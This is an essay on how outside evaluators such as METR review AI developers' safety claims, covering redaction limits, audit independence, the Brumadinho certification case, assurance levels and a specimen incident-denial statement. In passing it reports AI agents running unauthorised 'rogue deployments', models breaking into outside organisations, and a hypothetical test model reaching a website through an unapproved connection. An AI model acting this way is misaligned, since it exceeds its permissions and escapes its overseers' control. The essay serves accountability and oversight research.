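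Another METR review of the same August report shows how much the meaning of "METR reviewed it" can vary. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They published it on 20 October, when their colleagues had already been gathering evidence inside Anthropic for two months.

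### The redaction summary as a negative assurance

Near the top of its recent reports, METR summarises how much redactions affected what readers can see. In the OpenAI report, METR writes that, except where noted, the company "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." This is itself a negative assurance about OpenAI's redactions.

This assurance is stronger in one respect than an auditor's "nothing has come to our attention", because METR saw the text before and after OpenAI edited it and knew exactly what the company had removed. Its detection rate for important redactions should be close to 1. But the statement covers only redactions, not information that OpenAI never gave METR. For that information, the detection rate depends on what METR thought to ask for.

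The standard of importance is also narrow. Suppose OpenAI had removed a sentence showing that a manager knew about the attack a day earlier than the company had admitted. The sentence could matter a lot in court, but METR might consider it unimportant because none of its seven questions concerned the managers.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, shows how METR applied the standard. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that these models could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. It stated that, apart from the redactions mentioned in the report, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions. But it called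 the choice of which redactions to mention "a subjective judgment call", and said the companies had removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text.

METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it didn't consider solidly defensible or particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That METR didn't criticise a particular company is therefore weak evidence that it found nothing to criticise.

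How much the redaction statement should reassure a reader depends largely on how readily METR calls a redaction important. If a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that redactions removed something they would consider important, and METR would flag nine in ten such losses, a statement that flags none lowers that chance to 6%. If METR's standard is so high that it would flag only half of them, the chance falls only to 25%.

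The November assessment makes METR's clean statements more credible because it shows that METR will issue an unfavorable one when the redactions are serious. Its table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss is also more useful to readers than a single sentence.

The companies' powers over these publications, and how they used them, were:

| METR publication | Company's power | What the company did with it |
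|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage risk | Review before publication | Made no modifications |
| May 2026, automated research | Redaction and veto | Made no redactions |
| May 2026, four companies | Redaction of its own information, and silent withdrawal before approving any | Some removed supporting details |
| August 2026, OpenAI incident | Redaction of non-public information | Limited raw chain-of-thought excerpts to 30, among other cuts |
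| October 2026, misalignment | Redaction and veto | Made no redactions |
| November 2026, research speed | Redaction of non-public information | Removed most of the key evidence |

Anthropic removed nothing from the two reviews it could have vetoed, but it removed most of the key evidence from the assessment based on the deepest access. The difference probably reflects the contents more than Anthropic's attitude. A critique of a company's argument may contain few secrets, while an assessment based on internal research data contains many. Deeper access can therefore produce a conclusion that is better informed but harder for outsiders to check.

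Silent withdrawal creates a different problem, because readers can't tell whether a company left the four-company project after seeing METR's findings. If 30% of companies have a serious problem and half of those withdraw, only about 18% of the remaining companies will have one, so the published results will make the industry look safer than it is. However, METR's conclusion was unflattering, and all four named companies stayed in.

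### Critics and METR's defence

One reader replied to METR's summary of the four-company report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This is a fair description. METR can't do this kind of work without access, while a developer loses little by refusing it unless a law, its customers or its own public promises require an outside review.

Brinsa objects that Anthropic controlled the evidence in November, even though METR controlled its own conclusions. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions let outsiders check less of METR's work. He defended them by saying that the information had commercial value and might help rival developers speed up. METR reported Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

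Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. He suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version, which would let someone other than METR check the redacted evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the OpenAI investigation, defends METR's approach more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity. She argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. She thinks outside investigators should behave more like scientists than auditors, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers could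 then judge the evaluators too, and a company would gain less by choosing a friendly one.

Cotra says that anyone who reads the OpenAI report carefully can interpret it about as well as she can. That seems roughly right for the episodes it documents in detail, but less so for the statistics, which depend on AI analysis of transcripts that OpenAI has not published. The November assessment is much further from her ideal. Her point about imprecise claims explains why METR can't simply adopt auditing standards, since an auditor needs criteria and there are none yet for a "very low" risk of catastrophe.

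### How the reviews compare with limited assurance

None of these publications is a limited assurance report. The developers' central claims lack suitable criteria for judging them, and METR would probably fail an auditor's independence test, even without a fee, because it needs continued access. Still, METR did much more than a typical review of quarterly accounts, which consists of questions and comparisons.

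| METR publication | Where it falls short | Where it goes further |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage risk | One employee interview to check the company's answers | Detailed challenges to the argument, which led to corrections |
| March 2026, sabotage risk | Relied partly on the lack of known incidents | Disclosed which claims were weak and what its confidence depended on |
| May 2026, automated research | Saw only summaries of the survey follow-ups | Judged the company's evidence separately from its conclusion |
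| May 2026, four companies | Companies could withdraw silently | Tested the companies' internal models itself |
| August 2026, OpenAI incident | OpenAI set the period, and its oversight was out of scope | Examined raw records and tested whether they were complete |
| October 2026, misalignment | Used a single company document | Published its disclosure of the veto and the limited access |
| November 2026, research speed | Readers can't see most of the key evidence | Spent 11 weeks inside the company and produced its own estimate |

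The October 2026 misalignment review is the furthest from limited assurance, which would normally require evidence beyond the company's own account. The May review of automated research is probably the best guide to whether a company's claim had enough support. The November assessment may have had the best evidence, but its readers have to take the most on trust.

Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition more easily than the operational one, because it has written about needing good relationships with developers.

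None of METR's published reviews examined why a company dismissed someone or delayed a model. METR's team already had the new access on 30 November, when Amodei denied that an incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, so it might have been able to check the incident records and the first written proposal for the delay. But it could have done so only if Anthropic had agreed to make the reason for the delay part of METR's work.

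## Who should issue such a statement, and on what evidence

A developer that wants people to believe its account of a dismissal or a delay can choose who gives that account. METR is one option, but it sees only what the developer agrees to show it, and its staff know more about AI models than about employment disputes. The table compares how seven possible issuers would typically work.

| Issuer | Access | Skill | Independence | Liability for carelessness | Speed |
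|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spokesperson | What colleagues pass on | Communication | None | Rarely personal | Hours |
| Officer who certifies personally | Can demand most records | Depends on the post | None | Can be personal | Days |
| Internal audit | Wide and permanent | Strong on process | Partial | Mostly their jobs | Days to weeks |
| Law firm hired by the board | Documents and interviews | Strong on motive, weak on logs | Depends on the directors | Mostly to the client | Months |
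| Nonprofit evaluator | Negotiated each time | Strong on models | May take no fee but needs access | Usually little | Weeks to months |
| Audit firm | Set by contract | Strong on records and sampling | Professional rules, but the client pays | To the addressee and the profession | Weeks to months |
| Public body | Can sometimes compel | Varies widely | High, apart from politics | Little | Months to years |

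Less independent issuers can respond faster, so a developer under pressure to answer the same day will nearly always use a spokesperson. This is fine if the spokesperson only passes on a statement signed by someone better informed.

Having to sign a statement personally gives an officer a reason to check it, though it doesn't make them independent. American law already requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its quarterly and annual reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) cites evidence that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings, and suggests doing the same for AI. Company officers might respond similarly, or they might ask their lawyers for vaguer wording. A head of security who signs "I have read the incident register" is also more useful than a head of communications who signs "we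 take incidents seriously".

Internal auditors have much of an officer's access and less reason to want a particular answer, because they report to the board and don't run the departments they examine. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive employed by the developer directs the work and brings in outside specialists. The company's own auditors could then handle the most sensitive records. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already make someone responsible for assessing their risk controls and report the results to the board, though that person need not be an internal auditor.

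Gomez and colleagues also say that audit findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because models and the ways of attacking them keep changing. Findings about who can approve or override a release stay accurate for much longer. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developers made major releases about every 110 days. At that pace, an annual audit of one model would miss about two releases in three, while an annual audit of the approval process might still be accurate.

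Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone "insufficiently independent" to give outsiders credible assurance. They are probably right about public denials, since the board can keep an unwelcome report to itself. But before the company issued a denial, an internal auditor could tell the board within days whether a required review was missing.

### A paid certificate at Brumadinho

Hiring an outsider doesn't solve the problem if the outsider depends on the client. In January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed at Brumadinho, Brazil, killing 270 people. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of the German certification company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable. It did so despite documented signs of serious structural risk, according to ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026). ECCHR is a human rights organisation that helped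 file a criminal complaint against TÜV SÜD.

The mining company Vale, which owned the Brumadinho dam, told investors that 100% of its dams had stability certificates. This may have been literally true of the Brumadinho dam, which did have one. But the SEC (2022) alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits since 2016, obtained numerous fraudulent certificates, and known for years that the dam fell short of international standards.

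*TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*, a case profile by the business and human rights group BHRRC, reports that employees of the certifier, TÜV SÜD, noticed during an inspection that the dam did not reach the necessary stability factors. These factors compare a dam's strength with the forces acting on it. Instead of refusing to certify the dam, the employees reportedly used new and faulty calculation methods under which it passed.

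If this account is right, the certifier changed its method after seeing an unwelcome result. AI evaluators could do this even more easily, because most AI risks have no agreed number to compare with a threshold. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results.

A certifier that refuses to sign can lose the client at once, and the client can then try another firm. A wrong certificate may do the certifier no harm for years. Suppose a certifier would pass every safe dam and 20% of unsafe ones. If the owner asked only one firm, its certificate should lower a reader's belief that the dam is unsafe from 30% to 8%. If the owner would try up to five such firms until one signed, and the firms' errors were independent, an unsafe dam would get a certificate 67% of the time, and a certificate should lower the reader's belief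 only to 22%. An AI developer should therefore disclose every reviewer it approached, including any that declined or withdrew.

A fee that doesn't depend on the result helps, but the reviewer may still hope for more work from the lab. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor with six equal clients would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay under such limits with so few leading developers to serve, and they want the field to find ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the companies under audit.

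Vale settled with the SEC in 2023 for $55.9 million, which the SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023) divides into a $25 million penalty and $30.9 million in repaid gains and interest. That is less than 6% of what the SEC says Vale raised in American debt markets while misleading investors. NYU SEED's *Final Judgment as to Defendant Vales S.A* (2023) records that Vale consented to the judgment without admitting or denying the allegations. According to Vale, the SEC also agreed not to oppose the dismissal of all claims that the company had acted with fraudulent or reckless intent. The settlement therefore doesn't establish that Vale knew the certificates were wrong.

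The certifier's own liability is still undecided nearly eight years after the Brumadinho dam collapse, which is a long time to wait for a penalty that is supposed to make certifiers careful. A Brazilian criminal trial of 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD opened in February 2026. In May, a Munich court held three days of hearings on a civil claim against TÜV SÜD and announced that it would hear technical experts and witnesses (Pogust Goodhead, *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich*, 2026). On 1 December, Nascimento reported that the engineers who certified the dam would testify in Munich (*Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos*, 2026).

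### Four levels of assurance for AI

Even an independent reviewer may see too little to support a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how far an audit went. Several authors work at METR or Apollo Research, which already assess AI models and could gain work from the proposal. The paper's cost figures are its own rough estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | What remains untested |
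|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of several versions of one system, some internal documents, key staff | Whether practice matches the documents, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial view of the models' inner workings, samples of logs, past incidents, decision records, staff from several departments | Anything outside the samples, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
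| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, record and relevant employee, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several separate audit teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | Entirely new ways of evading the checks, unknown flaws in the cryptography |

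The more access the auditor has, the more confidence its report provides. A clean AAL-1 report means the auditor found no glaring problems while relying heavily on what the company said. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathered itself, but still assumes that the company isn't deceiving it. An AAL-3 conclusion is highly likely to be true, though someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would still not rely on it when the stakes were very high. An AAL-4 conclusion is meant to be reliable even if the company would cheat at every opportunity. AAL-4 draws on arms control, and governments might use it to verify a US-China agreement.

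Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. These could include, for example, any company that in the past year had produced a system within three months of the state of the art. Writing in January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

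The paper's sample AAL-1 conclusion is a negative assurance: after three weeks of testing, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." It gives the testing period and the kind of access, which makes it much better than most developers' denials. But it is about what a model can do, and an auditor at this level would have little basis for confirming that no incident had occurred, because auditors receive information on past incidents only from AAL-2 onward. Internal messages matter most for a denial of motive, and auditors get continuous access to them only at AAL-3.

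An accurate audit of one model can also mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this error "portfolio blindness". In 2026, the models that broke into outside organisations were being tested, so a careful audit of the products on sale could have missed the problem. Audit conclusions also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues propose that each one state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and lapse when those conditions change.

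The developers' industry body wants less access than this. The position in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is that outside assessments can complement internal work but not replace it, that developers should use them where appropriate, and that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary. The forum describes three uses for them:

- confirming the developer's own tests, by repeating them or by checking the methods and reasoning;
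- testing the model with methods that the assessor chooses;
- adding expertise that the developer lacks, for example in biosecurity.

Confirmation comes closest to checking a denial, but the forum acknowledges that a reviewer who reads documents learns how the company designed its safeguards, which may differ from how they work in practice. The forum also lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common flaws that reviewers find. That warning is too strict for a good search, but it is sound when nobody has measured the search's detection rate.

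The forum is right that every additional person with access to a model is another possible source of leaks, and that few organisations can do this work securely. But someone has to decide what access is "minimum necessary", and a company under suspicion shouldn't decide that alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest quick independent mediation of disputes. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should draw an adverse inference.

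They also describe ways to protect trade secrets. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and a small "clean team" can read the most sensitive material, as happens before mergers. The company can then publish a summary, with the auditor's confirmation that it is fair. Supporting most denials should require revealing fewer secrets than supporting a claim about a model's abilities. For example, a company can publish the date someone first proposed a delay without revealing how it trains its models.

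### The least evidence for each kind of denial

The table gives the least evidence that would support each kind of denial, along with the issuer best placed to make it.

| Denial | Least evidence that would support it | Best-placed issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Motive: "The dismissal was not about safety." | Messages and drafts from before the decision, what started the inquiry, how the company treated similar cases, and the dismissed person's account | A law firm reporting in writing to directors who took no part in the decision |
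| Event: "No incident took place." | A definition of "incident", the incident register, and a log search with known coverage and a measured detection rate | A technical evaluator, with an officer's signed confirmation that the records are complete |
| Finding: "We found no evidence of misuse." | What the company searched, how, and how many planted cases the search found | The developer's security team, with an outside evaluator planting the cases |
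| Process: "No required review was skipped." | The rule in force at the time, a full list of the cases it covered, and a dated record for each | Internal audit for the board, an audit firm for outsiders |

If every director took part in a decision, a law firm is a poor choice to state that the decision was not made for a particular reason. A public body that can compel people to hand over messages is a better choice, though it will be slower. Even when there are independent directors, the firm should publish its findings in enough detail for readers to see what it examined. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review did not give that much detail.

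A developer that can't meet the minimum can still make a narrower, useful statement. For example, it can say, "We dismissed her for reading an executive's email," which gives its reason and lets others test it. To add "and it had nothing to do with safety," it would need evidence about everyone who influenced the decision.

### A specimen statement

A denial that an incident prompted a delay needs the evidence listed for both motives and events. Suppose an imaginary developer, Larch, postpones the training of its next model and asks an outside evaluator to examine its explanation. The evaluator could write:

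> This statement is for Larch's board and for customers who use Larch 4 under contract. We examined two claims Larch made on 12 March 2027: that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that its register listed every incident from 1 September 2026 to 26 February 2027, when Larch approved the delay. We counted as an incident any unauthorised access to Larch's systems, or any unapproved action by a Larch model on an outside system, whether or not it did harm. An incident "prompted" the delay if it was a reason for the first proposal, or if the delay would not have won enough votes without it. We read the first written proposal, dated 11 January, every later draft and the minutes, and separately interviewed the two people who proposed the delay and the five who voted on it. We also searched the network logs for unlisted incidents, and tested the search by planting 60 simulated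 incidents in a copy of the logs, of which it found 57. Larch had no logs for 8% of its test runs, and we did not examine personal phones. This work gives limited assurance; a fuller examination would have included interviews with everyone who worked on the plan and a search of their messages. We report one exception. On 3 February a model under test reached an outside website through an unapproved connection, an incident the register lists. One of the five voters told us it made them readier to support the delay. All five voted for the delay, and three votes were enough. Based on this work, nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that either claim is materially wrong. Larch paid us $400,000 in advance, having first approached one other evaluator, which declined for lack of staff. We accept liability to the addressees for carelessness, up to $2 million. Our lead evaluator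 signed this statement by name on 9 April 2027, and Larch's chief security officer has separately signed a confirmation that Larch gave us all the relevant records it knows of.

The exception is probably the most useful paragraph. A reader who thinks an incident "prompted" a decision if it influenced anyone can use the facts in the statement to disagree with its conclusion. Larch's press office would probably have left out the February incident, and might honestly have thought it irrelevant.

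The search found 95% of the planted cases and covered 92% of the test runs, so its detection rate was about 87%. If real incidents resemble the planted ones and the evaluator is honest, a reader who thought there was a 30% chance of an unlisted incident should now put it at about 5%. No such figure is available for the reasons behind the delay, because the evidence about them depends on the documents and on how candid seven people were.

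A month's work and $400,000 is a lot for one denial, and journalists won't wait that long. On the first day, Larch could say that its security chief had checked the register and found no incident listed as a reason for the delay, and that an evaluator would report by 9 April. For less important denials, it could let an outsider pick a few at random for examination. If Larch issues 20 a year, examining all of them would cost $8 million and examining four would cost $1.6 million. With four examinations, each false denial would have a one in five chance of being examined. Even if every examination of a false denial exposed the lie, this would deter Larch only if exposure harmed it more than five times as much as lying benefited it.

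The cap on liability also addresses the objection that the threat of lawsuits would drive small evaluators away. Suppose an evaluator estimates a 1% chance that its report will lead to a successful claim for $50 million. The expected cost is $500,000, more than its whole fee, and an evaluator that works for free has even less reason to accept the risk. With a $2 million cap, the expected cost falls to $20,000. Brundage and colleagues worry that without a cap, auditors would turn down the riskiest systems, where their work is most valuable.

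One proposal would legally protect auditors who act in good faith, follow disclosed rules and handle secrets responsibly. The proposal also warns against a gap in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable. Developers can already promise by contract not to sue reviewers who meet such conditions or retaliate against them. A rule like this would protect an evaluator whose well-designed search missed an incident, but it should not protect one that switched to an easier test after the first test failed, as BHRRC describes at Brumadinho.

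### Statements on a schedule

Larch could avoid all this trouble, and any penalty for a false statement, by never explaining its delays.

A fixed schedule would make that silence more noticeable. Each quarter, every large developer could answer the same questions on the same day:

- Did any event meet the published definition of an incident?
- Did you release or internally deploy a model before finishing a required review?
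- Did you dismiss anyone who had made a protected safety report in the previous year?
- Did any outside reviewer decline, withdraw or complain about access?

Suppose companies with a problem stay silent 60% of the time. If companies without one are silent just as often, a reader learns nothing from silence. But if a schedule leads companies without a problem to answer 98% of the time, a missing answer should raise a reader's estimate of the chance of a problem from 30% to 93%. Some internet companies have used the same idea by regularly stating that they had received no secret government orders, so that users would notice if the statement disappeared.

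The schedule also makes it harder to claim ignorance, because a company that knows it must answer on 1 April has a reason to search in March. It can still search badly, so each answer should describe how the company searched and what the search covered. A company that has not looked should be able to say so, because that answer is true and lets readers see how little the company knows.

Companies would soon learn to write standard answers that reveal as little as possible, as they have with risk warnings to investors. Someone other than the developers should therefore write the questions and definitions, and an outside reviewer should check a random sample of the answers. In a small team, the answer to the dismissal question could identify the person dismissed, even if it is only a number. A developer could instead give that answer confidentially to a regulator and publish only the fact that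 it had done so.
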